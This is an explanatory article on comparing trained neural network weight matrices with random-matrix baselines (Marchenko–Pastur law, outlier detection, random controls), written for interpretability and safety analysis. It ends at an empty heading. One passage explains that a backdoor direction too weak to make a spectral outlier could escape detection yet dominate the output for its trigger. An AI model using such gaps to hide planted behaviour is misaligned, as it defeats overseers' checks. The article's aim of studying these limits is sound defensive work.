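# How far trained network weights depart from random baselines, and what that means for safety analysis

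## Weight matrices, random initialization and singular values

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. Engineers start with random weights, then run a training procedure that adjusts them a little at a time until the network does its task well. Random matrix theory, a branch of mathematics, predicts how large tables of random numbers behave, so researchers can compare trained weights with these predictions to see where they differ. These differences matter to people who work on AI safety because they want to find what a network has learned, and some of their tools come with proofs that apply only to untrained networks.

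### Layers and their matrices

The weights sit in rectangular tables, or matrices, and most of a network consists of layers built around one matrix each. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by its matrix W, adds a second list b (the bias, which many current models leave out), and passes every resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function f:

output = f(Wx + b)

Each row of W holds the weights of one neuron. The nonlinearity f matters because multiplying by any number of matrices in a row is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

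A stack of such layers is a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) trained one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network takes in 3,072 pixel values, has three hidden layers of 512 neurons each and returns one score per class. The matrix between its first two hidden layers holds 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights.

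Language models use a more complex design, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of blocks with the same layout. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) lists the matrices in a block. Four belong to attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. The query and key matrices turn each token's vector into a query and a key. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets how strongly the first token draws on the second. The value matrix produces the vector that the second token passes to the first, and the attention-output matrix maps the collected result back to the width of the block. A model runs several of these exchanges in parallel, in "heads" that each use a slice of the matrices.

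The attention step is followed by a feedforward step, which resembles a small MLP. The up-projection matrix widens the vector and the down-projection matrix narrows it. Many models add a gate-projection matrix, which makes a second widened vector. The model applies a nonlinearity to one of the two widened vectors and multiplies them entry by entry before narrowing the result. Newer designs have even more matrices. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-weight model that has an extra gate inside attention and splits most feedforward steps into many "experts", only some of which run for a given token.

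In most current models, the key and value matrices no longer have the same shape as the query matrix. A transformer writes text one token at a time, and fetching the earlier tokens' keys and values from memory for every new token slows it down badly. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. On a large Google model, this cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average benchmark score fell from 47.2 to 47.1. Most modern language models use this scheme, according to *HydraHead* (2026). DeepSeek-V3 instead projects its inputs into a smaller space that all heads share, as *LIMINAL* (2025) describes.

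A key matrix has fewer rows when the model has fewer key heads. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's 8-billion-weight model uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Staats and colleagues measured this model's weights, among others. Each head handles 128 numbers, so the key matrix has 8 × 128 = 1,024 rows. The aspect ratio in the table is the smaller dimension divided by the larger.

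| Matrix in Llama 3 8B | Outputs × inputs | Aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Query, attention-output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1 |
| Key, value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 0.25 |
| Up-projection, gate-projection | 14,336 × 4,096 | 0.29 |
| Down-projection | 4,096 × 14,336 | 0.29 |

### Random initialization and what training adds

The starting weights have to differ from one another, since identical neurons would receive identical corrections and never specialize. Random numbers are the easy way to get that, and the only delicate choice is how large to make them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out the usual answer for ReLU networks. Take a neuron with n inputs and independent weights w that average zero. Its output before the nonlinearity is a sum of n products, with variance n × Var(w) × E[x²], where E[x²] is the average squared input. Those inputs come out of the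 previous layer's ReLU, which wipes out the negative half, so E[x²] is half the previous layer's variance. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by n × Var(w) / 2. To keep the signal the same size from layer to layer, that factor must equal 1, which gives

Var(w) = 2/n

or 1/n for layers without a ReLU.

An error in the initial scale compounds with depth. With weight variance 1/n in a ReLU network, signals shrink by a factor of √2 per layer, or about 33,000 over thirty layers. Kaiming He and colleagues found that a 30-layer network stalled completely under the older 1/n rule but trained under their 2/n rule, while a 22-layer network trained under either. Shallow networks work with a wider range of scales. *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a sweep of 25 starting scales in a small digit-recognition MLP, which learned stably at standard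 deviations between 0.01 and 0.1 and became unstable from about 1 upwards.

Language-model builders initialize weights in different ways. The baseline models in *ArchSpace* (2026) use a standard deviation of √(2/(5d)) for vectors of width d and discard draws beyond three standard deviations. They also divide the matrices that write back into the main vector by the square root of the number of blocks. At Llama's width of 4,096, the base formula gives about 0.010, whereas He's rule gives 0.022. The configuration of Llama-3.1-8B, which *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) reproduces, lists 0.02. The software would use that value to initialize a fresh copy, but Meta may have used a different one. Since reasonable choices differ by a factor of two, anyone who compares trained weights with random ones has to choose which initialization to use as the baseline.

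Training then moves the weights by gradient descent. A loss function scores how badly the network does on its data, the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step goes the other way. In the notation of Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, with θ for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size:

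θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Every trained matrix is its random initialization plus the sum of its training updates, W = W₀ + ΔW. Engineers usually also apply weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step, so the contribution of W₀ shrinks a little during training. *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that the standard deviation of weights in language models grows during training despite weight decay, and grows much faster when it starts at 0.006 than at 0.02. The standard deviation of a trained matrix is therefore a poor guide to its value at initialization.

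### Singular values

A useful change can be small in every entry of ΔW but large in combination, so looking at one weight at a time is not very informative. The singular value decomposition captures these combined changes because it describes a matrix by what it does to directions.

Take the matrix W with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3), and feed it the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The output is

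(6 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8, −4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8) = (10, 0).

W maps the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) to (0, 5). So W stretches one direction tenfold and the other fivefold, and the two outputs are again perpendicular. The stretch factors 10 and 5 are the singular values of W. The input directions are its right singular vectors, and the output directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are its left singular vectors. Every matrix can be described this way, written as W = USVᵀ, where U contains the output directions, S has the singular values along its diagonal, and V contains the input directions. A 512 × 512 matrix has 512 singular values, and a 1,024 × 4,096 key matrix has 1,024. The full list of a matrix's singular values is called its spectrum.

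The squares of the four entries add up to 36 + 64 + 16 + 9 = 125, and so do the squares of the singular values, 100 + 25. The two sums are equal for any matrix. The overall size of the weights therefore fixes the total, and the spectrum shows how that total is divided among directions.

A rough calculation shows why singular values are a good place to look for learning. Suppose a 512 × 512 matrix starts with random entries of variance 1/512. Its largest singular value is then close to 2, as the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for random matrices. Suppose training adds the same small positive number to every entry, equal to a tenth of the initial entries' standard deviation. The change would be hard to see in a histogram of the weights. But the added matrix has a single nonzero singular value of about 2.3, and adding it makes one singular value of the sum clearly larger than all the others.

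Real training has some tendency to work like this. Theorists can solve the whole course of learning in networks without nonlinearities, and Simon and colleagues describe how these networks consistently learn the strongest directions in the relation between inputs and outputs before the weaker ones. Networks with nonlinearities also often learn simple functions before complex ones.

A matrix's shape affects its smallest singular values. A square random matrix has many singular values near zero, while those of a clearly rectangular one all start well above zero. Staats and colleagues argue that training can therefore store information in a rectangular matrix by shrinking one direction relative to its neighbours, but has little room to do so where most directions start near zero. This argument covers only what is possible, but it means that small singular values in query matrices and key matrices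 need separate treatment.

### Lazy and feature-learning regimes

How far weights travel depends on more than how much the network learns. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name lazy training to runs in which the loss falls while the weights hardly move. The network then behaves like its own straight-line approximation around the starting point:

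f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

When a network's output is multiplied by a large constant α, weight changes of order 1/α are enough to change the output by a useful amount, so training can finish with the weights barely changed. In the opposite case, the feature-learning or "rich" regime, the weights change substantially, and so do the network's internal responses to a given input. Simon and colleagues show both regimes in a 200-neuron network that learns to imitate a three-neuron one. With α = 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the three target directions. The loss also drops with α = 30, but the weights move negligibly.

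Lazy training usually reduces performance. Chizat and colleagues found that image-recognition networks performed worse as their training became lazier. Staats and colleagues trained the same MLP on CIFAR-10 and got 44% accuracy with lazy training and 53% with ordinary training.

In theory, a network with the standard starting scale becomes lazy as its width goes to infinity, provided the training steps are small. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) points out that practical networks have finite width and are trained with larger steps than that theory allows, which plausibly explains why they learn features anyway. But Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a purpose, comes close to the straight-line approximation for language models. If so, a model can learn features in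 its main training and then pick up later behaviour through comparatively small changes to its weights.

### Ablation and perplexity

A spectrum shows that a direction is unusual, but not whether the network uses it. The standard way to check is ablation, which means deleting part of the network and measuring how much worse it performs. In the 2-by-2 example, deleting the smaller singular value means replacing 5 with 0 and rebuilding the matrix, which leaves the rows (6, 8) and (0, 0). Staats and colleagues applied this to language models. They sorted each matrix's singular values into tenths, set one tenth to zero in all matrices of a given type, and measured how much worse the model performed.

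For language models the damage is commonly a rise in perplexity. To compute it, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the negative logarithms, and exponentiate:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(next token))

Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

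A large loss of accuracy after ablation shows that a network depends on the part removed, but not that training put anything there. Staats and colleagues trained two MLPs on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights. The normal network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. The researchers then removed singular values from the first two layers of each network until 80% of the summed singular values were gone. The normal network still scored 50%, while the frozen one fell to random guessing. The frozen layers had learned nothing, but the network still needed them because its later layers had learned to use the outputs of those particular random weights.

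### Random controls

Suppose a friend claims they can tell two brands of cola apart, and names the right one in seven cups out of ten. The null hypothesis is the uninteresting explanation, that the friend is guessing. Someone guessing would get seven or more right about 17% of the time, so the result is weak evidence. Ten out of ten would be much stronger evidence, since someone guessing would get all ten right only about once in a thousand tries.

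But suppose one brand came from the fridge and the other from the cupboard. The friend may now score ten out of ten without tasting any difference, and calculating the odds of guessing correctly won't reveal this. A control would. If someone who has lost their sense of taste also scores ten with the same cups, the test was measuring temperature.

A random control is a random matrix or network of the same shape as the trained one, put through the same measurement. Thamm and colleagues use random matrix theory as this control and call it a "zero information hypothesis". They also describe a case where it fails. If a network is trained to copy a random network of the same design perfectly, it has learned everything there was to learn, but its weights still look random. A matrix can therefore match the random prediction and still contain learned information.

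A random control should also match the scale of the trained weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used two main kinds of control. One was the network before its first training step, and the other was the trained network with each matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. The second kind behaved more like the trained model, and the researchers suspect this is because weights grow during training. A comparison with the untrained network mixes the effects of that growth with those of any structure the network has learned.

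One of the two ways randomness enters safety analysis is as a baseline, where a finding must be stronger than what a random network produces before it counts as real. Heap and colleagues applied this baseline to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a few active "features" that people can try to interpret. In many settings, the usual quality scores were about as high for randomized language models as for trained ones, so a high score alone cannot show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

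Researchers also prove or tune methods on random networks in the hope of using them on trained ones. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any examples. They aim to catch rare and catastrophic behaviour that sampling would miss. Their proofs assume independent weights with He's variance of 2/n. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights in response to the same data, so they are no longer independent after the first step. Whether the method still works depends on how much structure training has added.

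## Comparing a weight matrix with the Marchenko–Pastur law

Researchers usually start measuring what training has added to a matrix by comparing its spectrum with that of a random matrix of the same shape. The comparison has five steps:

1. Take one weight matrix from the network.
2. Compute its singular values.
3. Estimate the variance of the matrix's random part, which researchers call the noise variance.
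4. Use the Marchenko–Pastur law to work out the bulk, the range of singular values that pure noise of that variance would produce.
5. List the singular values that fall outside the bulk. These are the outliers.

In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) plotted the spectrum of a 512 × 512 weight matrix from a small image classifier before and after training it on CIFAR-10. At initialization, the squared singular values ran from 0 to about 3.2, with a sharp cutoff. After training, most still filled a bulk of about the same width, but several lay well beyond it, and the largest was about 7.2.

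### The law and its assumptions

Call the larger dimension of the matrix n and the smaller one m, so that the aspect ratio is β = m/n. Suppose the entries are independent, with mean zero and variance v. As the matrix grows with β fixed, its singular values fill the range between two edges:

s₋ = √(nv) × (1 − √β)  and  s₊ = √(nv) × (1 + √β)

If the entry variance is 1/n, then √(nv) is 1 and the edges are 1 ± √β. The law also gives the density of singular values between these edges:

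p(s) = √((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)) / (πβs)

For a square matrix this simplifies to √(4 − s²)/π, which is a quarter circle. Many papers work with squared singular values, so an edge of 1.5 in one paper may appear as 2.25 in another.

Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, state the law for any independent entries with mean zero and finite variance, whether or not they are Gaussian. A clean upper edge also requires a finite fourth moment (the average of the entries' fourth powers), which Gavish and Donoho (2013) assume in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*. Martin and Mahoney explain that if very large entries are common enough to make the fourth moment infinite, the spectrum has no upper edge.

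Training breaks the assumption that a matrix's entries are independent. Most analyses therefore treat the trained matrix as a sum, W = R + S, where R is random with independent entries and S is a low-rank learned signal. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) calls this split a modelling device and does not claim that trained networks have this form. So an outlier is good evidence that the matrix is not purely random, but weaker evidence that the rest of it is noise.

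### Worked examples

The table gives the bulk for Llama 3 8B's query and key matrices, and for one of the 32 heads in a query matrix, since researchers sometimes analyse heads separately. Each bulk is calculated twice, first with an entry variance of 1/4,096 and then with the standard deviation of 0.02 from the model's configuration.

| Matrix | Aspect ratio | Bulk, variance 1/4,096 | Bulk, standard deviation 0.02 |
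|---|---|---|---|
| Query, 4,096 × 4,096 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2.56 |
| Key, 1,024 × 4,096 | 0.25 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.64 to 1.92 |
| One query head, 128 × 4,096 | 0.03 | 0.82 to 1.18 | 1.05 to 1.51 |

A singular value of 1.7 is within the bulk for the query matrix under either variance. For the key matrix, it is an outlier under the first variance but within the bulk under the second. A singular value of 0.1 would be within the bulk for the query matrix but far below it for the key matrix. According to *SETOL* (2025), well-trained rectangular layers have no singular values at zero. Random ones don't either, so the absence of zeros is not evidence of learning.

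In the formula for the edges, n is the larger dimension of the matrix. It is easily confused with the number of inputs, which initialization rules use to set the variance. Llama's up-projection matrix has 14,336 outputs and 4,096 inputs, so n is 14,336. With variance 1/4,096, the factor √(nv) is √3.5 = 1.87, and the bulk runs from 0.87 to 2.87. Someone who assumed that √(nv) was 1 would get 0.47 to 1.53 and count many of a random matrix's singular values as outliers.

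### Setting the variance

The simplest choice is the weights' variance at initialization, but this can be uncertain even when the code is public. Martin and Mahoney initialized their matrix with Glorot's rule, a common alternative to He's rule that sets the variance to 2/(inputs + outputs). That gives 1/512 here, so the squared singular values should have reached 4 rather than 3.2. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that some software discards Gaussian draws beyond two standard deviations, which lowers the variance by 23% and the squared edge to 3.1.

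A larger problem is that weights grow during training. *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields* (2026) followed 42 matrices through one training run. The logarithm of the entries' scale rose by 1.26 in query and key matrices and by about 0.75 in value and attention-output matrices. If these are natural logarithms, the entries grew about 3.5-fold and 2.1-fold. If a square matrix grew 3.5-fold and stayed completely random, its bulk would extend from 0 to 7 instead of from 0 to 2, and 64% of its singular values would lie above the original edge. The initial variance is therefore a poor choice for the Marchenko–Pastur law of a trained matrix, and a single growth factor for the whole network would not correct it.

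The empirical variance is the average squared entry of the trained matrix. It adjusts to the matrix's overall scale, but outliers inflate it because the squared entries and the squared singular values have the same sum. For a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with entry variance 1/4,096, that sum is about 4,096. Ten outliers of size 20 would add 4,000 and nearly double the estimated variance. The predicted upper edge of the bulk would then move from 2 to 2.81, and an eleventh outlier at 2.5 would be counted as part of the bulk.

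*Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a second pass. It computes the edge from the empirical variance, subtracts from that variance the contribution of everything above the edge, and recomputes the edge. In the example, the first pass finds the ten large outliers, and the second moves the edge back to near 2 and finds the eleventh. One correction may not be enough if a matrix has many moderate outliers, all below the first edge.

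Another option is to fit the law only to the middle of the spectrum. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on small image classifiers. The first, bulk eigenvalue matching, drops the largest and smallest 20% of the singular values and finds the scale at which the rest best match the law's quantiles. The second, Gaussian broadening, smooths the singular values into a curve and finds the scale at which the law's density best fits that curve.

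For an MLP trained on MNIST, the two methods found 51 and 47 outliers among the 1,024 singular values of the first layer. For CIFAR-10, the counts for the same layer were 226 and 260, and Nishikawa and colleagues note that these spectra fit the law less well. The choice of method had little practical effect on compression. When the researchers removed all singular values below the cut-off from every layer of another network, accuracy was 76.3% with either method. But the number of outliers is likely to differ by 10% or more between fitting methods.

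The median is a simpler alternative, because a few outliers barely move it. It still needs a conversion factor. Donoho, Gavish and Romanov (2020), in *ScreeNOT*, give the constant for a square matrix as 0.6528, so

v ≈ median squared singular value / (0.653 × n)

The constant depends on shape. Gavish and Donoho tabulate values that imply about 0.916 for an aspect ratio of 0.25.

Using the wrong constant can greatly inflate the outlier count. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) divides the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the larger dimension divided by the smaller. For a square matrix, the divisor is then 2 instead of the 0.653 that the law gives, and the standard formula for the edge puts the cut-off at 1.14 instead of 2. About 31% of the singular values of a purely random square matrix, or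 roughly 1,290 out of 4,096, lie above 1.14. The outlier counts that the paper reports for eleven language models therefore probably include a large part of the bulk.

The median also fails when there are many outliers. If a fifth of the singular values are outliers above the bulk, the median of the whole spectrum is the 62.5th percentile of the bulk. For a square matrix, the estimated edge is then about 2.55 instead of 2. In *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, Ettori (2026) applied the law to networks' activations rather than their weights, tuned the quantile, and found that values near the median gave the best balance between compression and accuracy. That makes the median a reasonable default for compression, but good accuracy does not prove that the estimated variance is correct.

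For a trained matrix, a fit to the bulk or a correctly scaled median is usually the best choice. Comparing the two is useful because a large disagreement may mean that the matrix has no bulk of the expected shape. Borodin and colleagues trained language models of the OLMo 2 design from scratch and found that, after 100 billion tokens or more, the spectra of attention heads had several narrow peaks that the law does not describe.

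*ScreeNOT* covers correlated noise. The user gives an upper limit k on the number of signal directions. The method discards the k largest singular values, fills the gap by extrapolating from the next ones, and calculates a cut-off from the resulting spectrum without assuming the Marchenko–Pastur shape. In one demonstration, Donoho and colleagues added four signal directions of strength 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a 500 × 500 matrix of correlated noise. The method kept the three strongest, which was the best choice for reconstructing the signal matrix. They expect the method to work poorly when k is large, which could be a problem for trained weights.

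The best cut-off for reconstructing a matrix is higher than the edge of the bulk. For a square matrix with independent noise, Gavish and Donoho's cut-off is 4/√3, or about 2.31, while the edge is 2. Singular values between the two are too large for pure noise, but noise has rotated their singular vectors so much that keeping them makes the reconstruction worse. These values are evidence of structure, but their directions need careful interpretation.

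### The margin at the edge

The edges are exact only for infinitely large matrices. In a finite random matrix, the largest singular value varies a little from draw to draw, and the Tracy–Widom distribution describes this variation. Nishikawa and colleagues add a corresponding margin to the squared upper edge. With entry variance 1/n, their cut-off is

s² = (1 + √β)² + t × n^(−2/3) × β^(−1/6) × (1 + √β)^(4/3)

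where t is a percentile of the Tracy–Widom distribution. For a cut-off that a random matrix exceeds 1% of the time, t is about 2.02. This raises the upper edge for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from 2 to 2.005, and for a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix from 1.5 to 1.506. An error of just 1% in the estimated standard deviation of the entries moves the first edge by 0.02, four times as much as the margin. The margin matters mainly for small matrices and borderline cases.

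The significance level matters when someone tests many matrices. Llama 3 8B has 32 blocks with seven large matrices each, or 224 in total. If all of them were random, about 22 would have a false outlier at the 10% level that Nishikawa and colleagues use, and about two would at the 1% level.

Learned structure can also be too weak to cross the edge. Suppose the signal S in a square matrix has a single direction with singular value x, and the random part has entry variance 1/n. Gavish and Donoho give the position of the resulting outlier as approximately

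x + 1/x, if x is greater than 1

For a square matrix, there is no outlier if x is below 1. In the earlier 512 × 512 example, training adds 10% of a standard deviation to every entry, so x is 2.26 and there is an outlier near 2.7. If training added only 4%, x would be 0.91 and the largest singular value would stay at the edge. The added structure would be just as systematic, but this test would not detect it. In general, the threshold for x is the fourth root of the aspect ratio, which is 0.71 for Llama's key matrices.

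### Choosing a random control

Researchers can use a random control instead of the formula. The simplest is a fresh Gaussian matrix with the same variance. Using one helps check the code and shows how much finite matrices vary, but otherwise gives the same information as the law, including the same errors if the variance is wrong.

A saved copy of the network from before training is the best control for what training changed. It includes details that a fresh Gaussian matrix lacks, such as discarded extreme draws or different scales in different layers. Some networks start from orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all equal, so they would depart greatly from the Marchenko–Pastur law before any training. However, developers often don't release this copy, and its scale no longer matches that of the weights by the end of training.

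The third control is the trained matrix with its entries shuffled into random positions. Shuffling preserves the distribution of values but destroys their arrangement. An outlier that disappears after shuffling depended on where the entries were, for example on several rows resembling one another, while one that survives came from the values themselves.

Outliers that remain after shuffling are usually due to a few very large entries. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with entry variance 1/4,096, a single entry of size 3 produces a singular value of about 3.3 wherever it sits. An isolated entry must be larger than 1 (64 standard deviations) to produce an outlier, so moderately heavy tails are not enough. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports that the entries of well-trained models typically follow a Laplace distribution,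 which has heavier tails than a Gaussian but finite moments. Such weights should still follow the Marchenko–Pastur law after shuffling.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, used shuffling to study a small MLP trained on part of MNIST for ten million steps. The network fitted its training images early, and its accuracy on new images peaked after about a million steps. Without weight decay, that accuracy then collapsed to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Over the same period, more and more outliers appeared in the shuffled matrices. Prakash and Martin call them "correlation traps", but shuffling had removed the correlations between positions, so the outliers must come from the values of the entries. Weight decay reduced both the outliers and the loss of accuracy. The outliers are a useful warning sign that requires no test data,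 but a result from such a small network is weak evidence of how often the same link would occur in large ones.

Shuffling a matrix's entries can mislead in two ways. It preserves their mean, so the outlier created by adding the same small number to every entry survives, even though no entry is large. Subtracting the mean first solves this. Shuffling also destroys differences in scale between rows. If one row has entries five times larger than the others but is otherwise random, it produces an outlier above 5 that disappears after shuffling and can be mistaken for evidence of correlations. For its own measurements, *A Mesoscopic View* makes copies of each matrix with rescaled rows, rescaled columns or both. The same copies could show whether an outlier comes only from scale.

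### Weight decay and matrix shape

Weight decay can move the spectrum without the network learning anything. Borodin and colleagues trained their models with a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0004. At the peak rate, decay multiplies every weight by 0.99996 at each step, so ten thousand steps with no other updates would shrink the weights by a third. The bulk of a square matrix would then end at 1.34 instead of 2, and the bulk of a key matrix would move from 0.5–1.5 to 0.34–1.01. If the baseline still used the initial variance, many of the key matrix's singular values would fall below the lower edge and look like learned structure. Re-estimating the variance fixes this, because shrinking all weights equally preserves the shape of the spectrum.

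In real training, the gradients keep rebuilding the directions the network uses while the initial random weights decay. A direction that training holds at strength 0.9 is hidden in a bulk with an edge at 2, but becomes an outlier once the edge has shrunk to 1.34. The number of outliers can therefore rise even if the learned part stays the same. The scale of the weights does not always change in one direction, either. Borodin and colleagues found that the overall size of the weights and the largest singular values peaked in models trained on about 100 billion tokens and were lower in models trained for longer.

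The Marchenko–Pastur law accounts for a matrix's aspect ratio, but many studies instead fit a power law to the large squared singular values and treat a slower fall-off as a sign of better training. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, point out that this can make well-trained long, narrow matrices look undertrained, because random matrices of that shape already have more concentrated spectra. Their example is the 512 × 100 final layer of an image classifier. For a random matrix of this shape with entry variance 1/512, the squared singular values run only from 0.31 to 2.08, whereas those of a random 512 × 512 matrix with the same variance run from 0 to 4.

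Their remedy, called FARMS (Fixed-Aspect-Ratio Matrix Subsampling), cuts each matrix into overlapping blocks that all have the same aspect ratio. It computes the spectrum of each block, pools the results and fits the power law to the pooled spectrum. Hu and colleagues tested this on pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller, by using the fitted values to decide how much to delete from each layer. Compared with the previous version of the method, FARMS lowered perplexity from 96.0 to 79.4 when they deleted 80% of the weights of LLaMA-7B, and from 2,029 to 414 when they deleted 70% of the weights of the 13-billion-weight model. All four pruned models were badly damaged, so the results support FARMS as a better way to rank layers but do not show that the new values measure training quality accurately.

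Cutting a matrix into blocks also makes it harder to detect structure that extends across the whole matrix. For example, a signal of strength 1.3 that involves all rows and columns of a square matrix about equally is above the detection threshold of 1, so it produces a visible outlier in the full matrix. In a block with half the rows and half the columns, the signal's strength falls by half, while the random bulk shrinks only by a factor of √2. The signal's strength relative to the bulk is then 0.92, which is below the threshold, so the outlier doesn't appear in any block. FARMS is therefore suited to comparing layers of different shapes, but a search for outliers should use the full matrix and the law for its own aspect ratio.

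## Outlier singular values and what they do in the network

Training produces outliers because gradient descent tends to change a weight matrix along a few strong directions. The theory also predicts how strong a learned direction must be to produce an outlier. A weaker direction doesn't produce one, even if the network relies on it.

### How a gradient step makes an outlier

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) worked this out for a network with one hidden layer in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*. Both layers start with Gaussian weights, the inputs x are Gaussian, and a fixed target function supplies the correct answers y. They freeze the second layer and take one gradient step on the first.

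For each hidden neuron, the step is an average over the training examples. Every example contributes its input x, multiplied by the network's error, by the neuron's outgoing weight a and by the slope of the nonlinearity at that point. The untrained network outputs almost nothing, so the error is roughly y itself. The slopes vary, but the variation largely averages out, and a single average slope μ can stand in for them. With step size η, this leaves

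change in the neuron's weights ≈ η × μ × a × (average of y times x)

The last factor is the same for every neuron, so all the neurons move along one line, by amounts that depend on a. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector has only one nonzero singular value. Ba and colleagues prove that the relative difference between the true step and this approximation shrinks to zero as the network and the data grow. If the step is large enough, one outlier appears and the other singular values barely change.

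The outlier's singular vector aligns only partly with the linear part of the target function, because the average of y times x comes from a finite sample and so mixes the target's direction with sampling error. If the target is linear and there are as many training examples as input dimensions, the formula of Ba and colleagues limits the squared overlap between the singular vector and the true direction to 0.5, however large the step. With ten examples per dimension, the limit is 0.91. Sampling error also makes the average vector longer, so scarce data makes the outlier both larger and less accurate. A large outlier is good evidence that training changed the matrix, but some of what it contains may reflect chance features of the training set.

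A network can have an outlier without having learned anything complicated. If the gradient step is just big enough to produce one, most individual weights barely change. Ba and colleagues prove that a new output layer fitted to such a network still can't beat the best linear predictor on the raw inputs. For some targets the network can beat that predictor, but only with a step larger by a factor of about the square root of the network's width, which changes the weight matrix by as much as its initial size.

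This theory covers the start of training with plain gradient descent. Language models train for many thousands of steps, usually with optimizers that rescale the gradient before applying it. Muon, a recent optimizer, makes all the singular values of an update roughly equal, so a single update is far from low-rank. The theory is a good reason to expect outliers, but it can't predict how many a finished language model will have.

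### When a learned direction becomes visible

Take a large square matrix R of random entries with variance 1/n, whose bulk ends at 2. Training adds one direction of strength t:

W = R + t × u vᵀ

Here v is the input direction that W has learned to respond to, u is the output direction in which it responds, and both have length 1. As before, such a direction produces an outlier at t + 1/t if t is greater than 1, and no outlier otherwise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, also derived how closely the outlier's singular vectors match u and v. If t is greater than 1,

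squared overlap with the true direction = 1 − 1/t²

The squared overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the measured singular vector and the true one. If t is 1 or less, the overlap is zero.

With t = 1.5, the outlier is at 2.17 and the squared overlap is 0.56, an angle of about 42 degrees. The outlier comes from the added matrix, but 44% of its singular vector (by squared length) is noise. Estimating the added matrix by keeping this outlier gives a squared error of 3.33, whereas leaving it out gives 2.25. This is why Gavish and Donoho set their cut-off for reconstruction at 2.31, which corresponds to t = 1.73.

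With t = 0.9, the spectrum looks like that of a random matrix. For the input v, the output is Rv + 0.9u. If n is 4,096, Rv has a length of about 1, but it is spread over 4,096 directions, with about 0.016 in each. The output along u is 0.9, which is 58 times as much and accounts for 45% of the output's squared length. A neuron in the next layer whose input weights point along u would respond strongly. A typical random input of length 1 has a component of about 0.016 along v, so it would produce about 0.014 along u, and the neuron would barely respond.

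So a matrix can pass the outlier test and still contain a learned direction that dominates the output when the right input arrives. One would expect this pattern from a backdoor, a planted behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. The test can miss this direction because the random part of the matrix already stretches some directions by a factor of nearly 2. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also treat random orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1. Adding a direction of any strength to such a matrix produces an outlier, and a strength of 0.9 would produce one at 1.55.

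In a rectangular matrix, an outlier's two singular vectors are not equally reliable. Adding a direction of strength 1 to a key matrix of Llama's shape, 1,024 × 4,096, produces an outlier at 1.58, just above the edge at 1.5. The outlier's output singular vector has a squared overlap of 0.60 with the true output direction, which has 1,024 components. Its input singular vector has a squared overlap of only 0.375 with the true input direction, which has 4,096. This matters because an analyst needs the input direction to know what the matrix responds to. The input direction would be the more reliable of the two in an up-projection matrix, which has more outputs than inputs.

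These formulas assume that the added direction is independent of the random part. After the first step of training, this is only approximately true, because backpropagated gradients depend on the random weights.

### Outlier counts in eleven transformers

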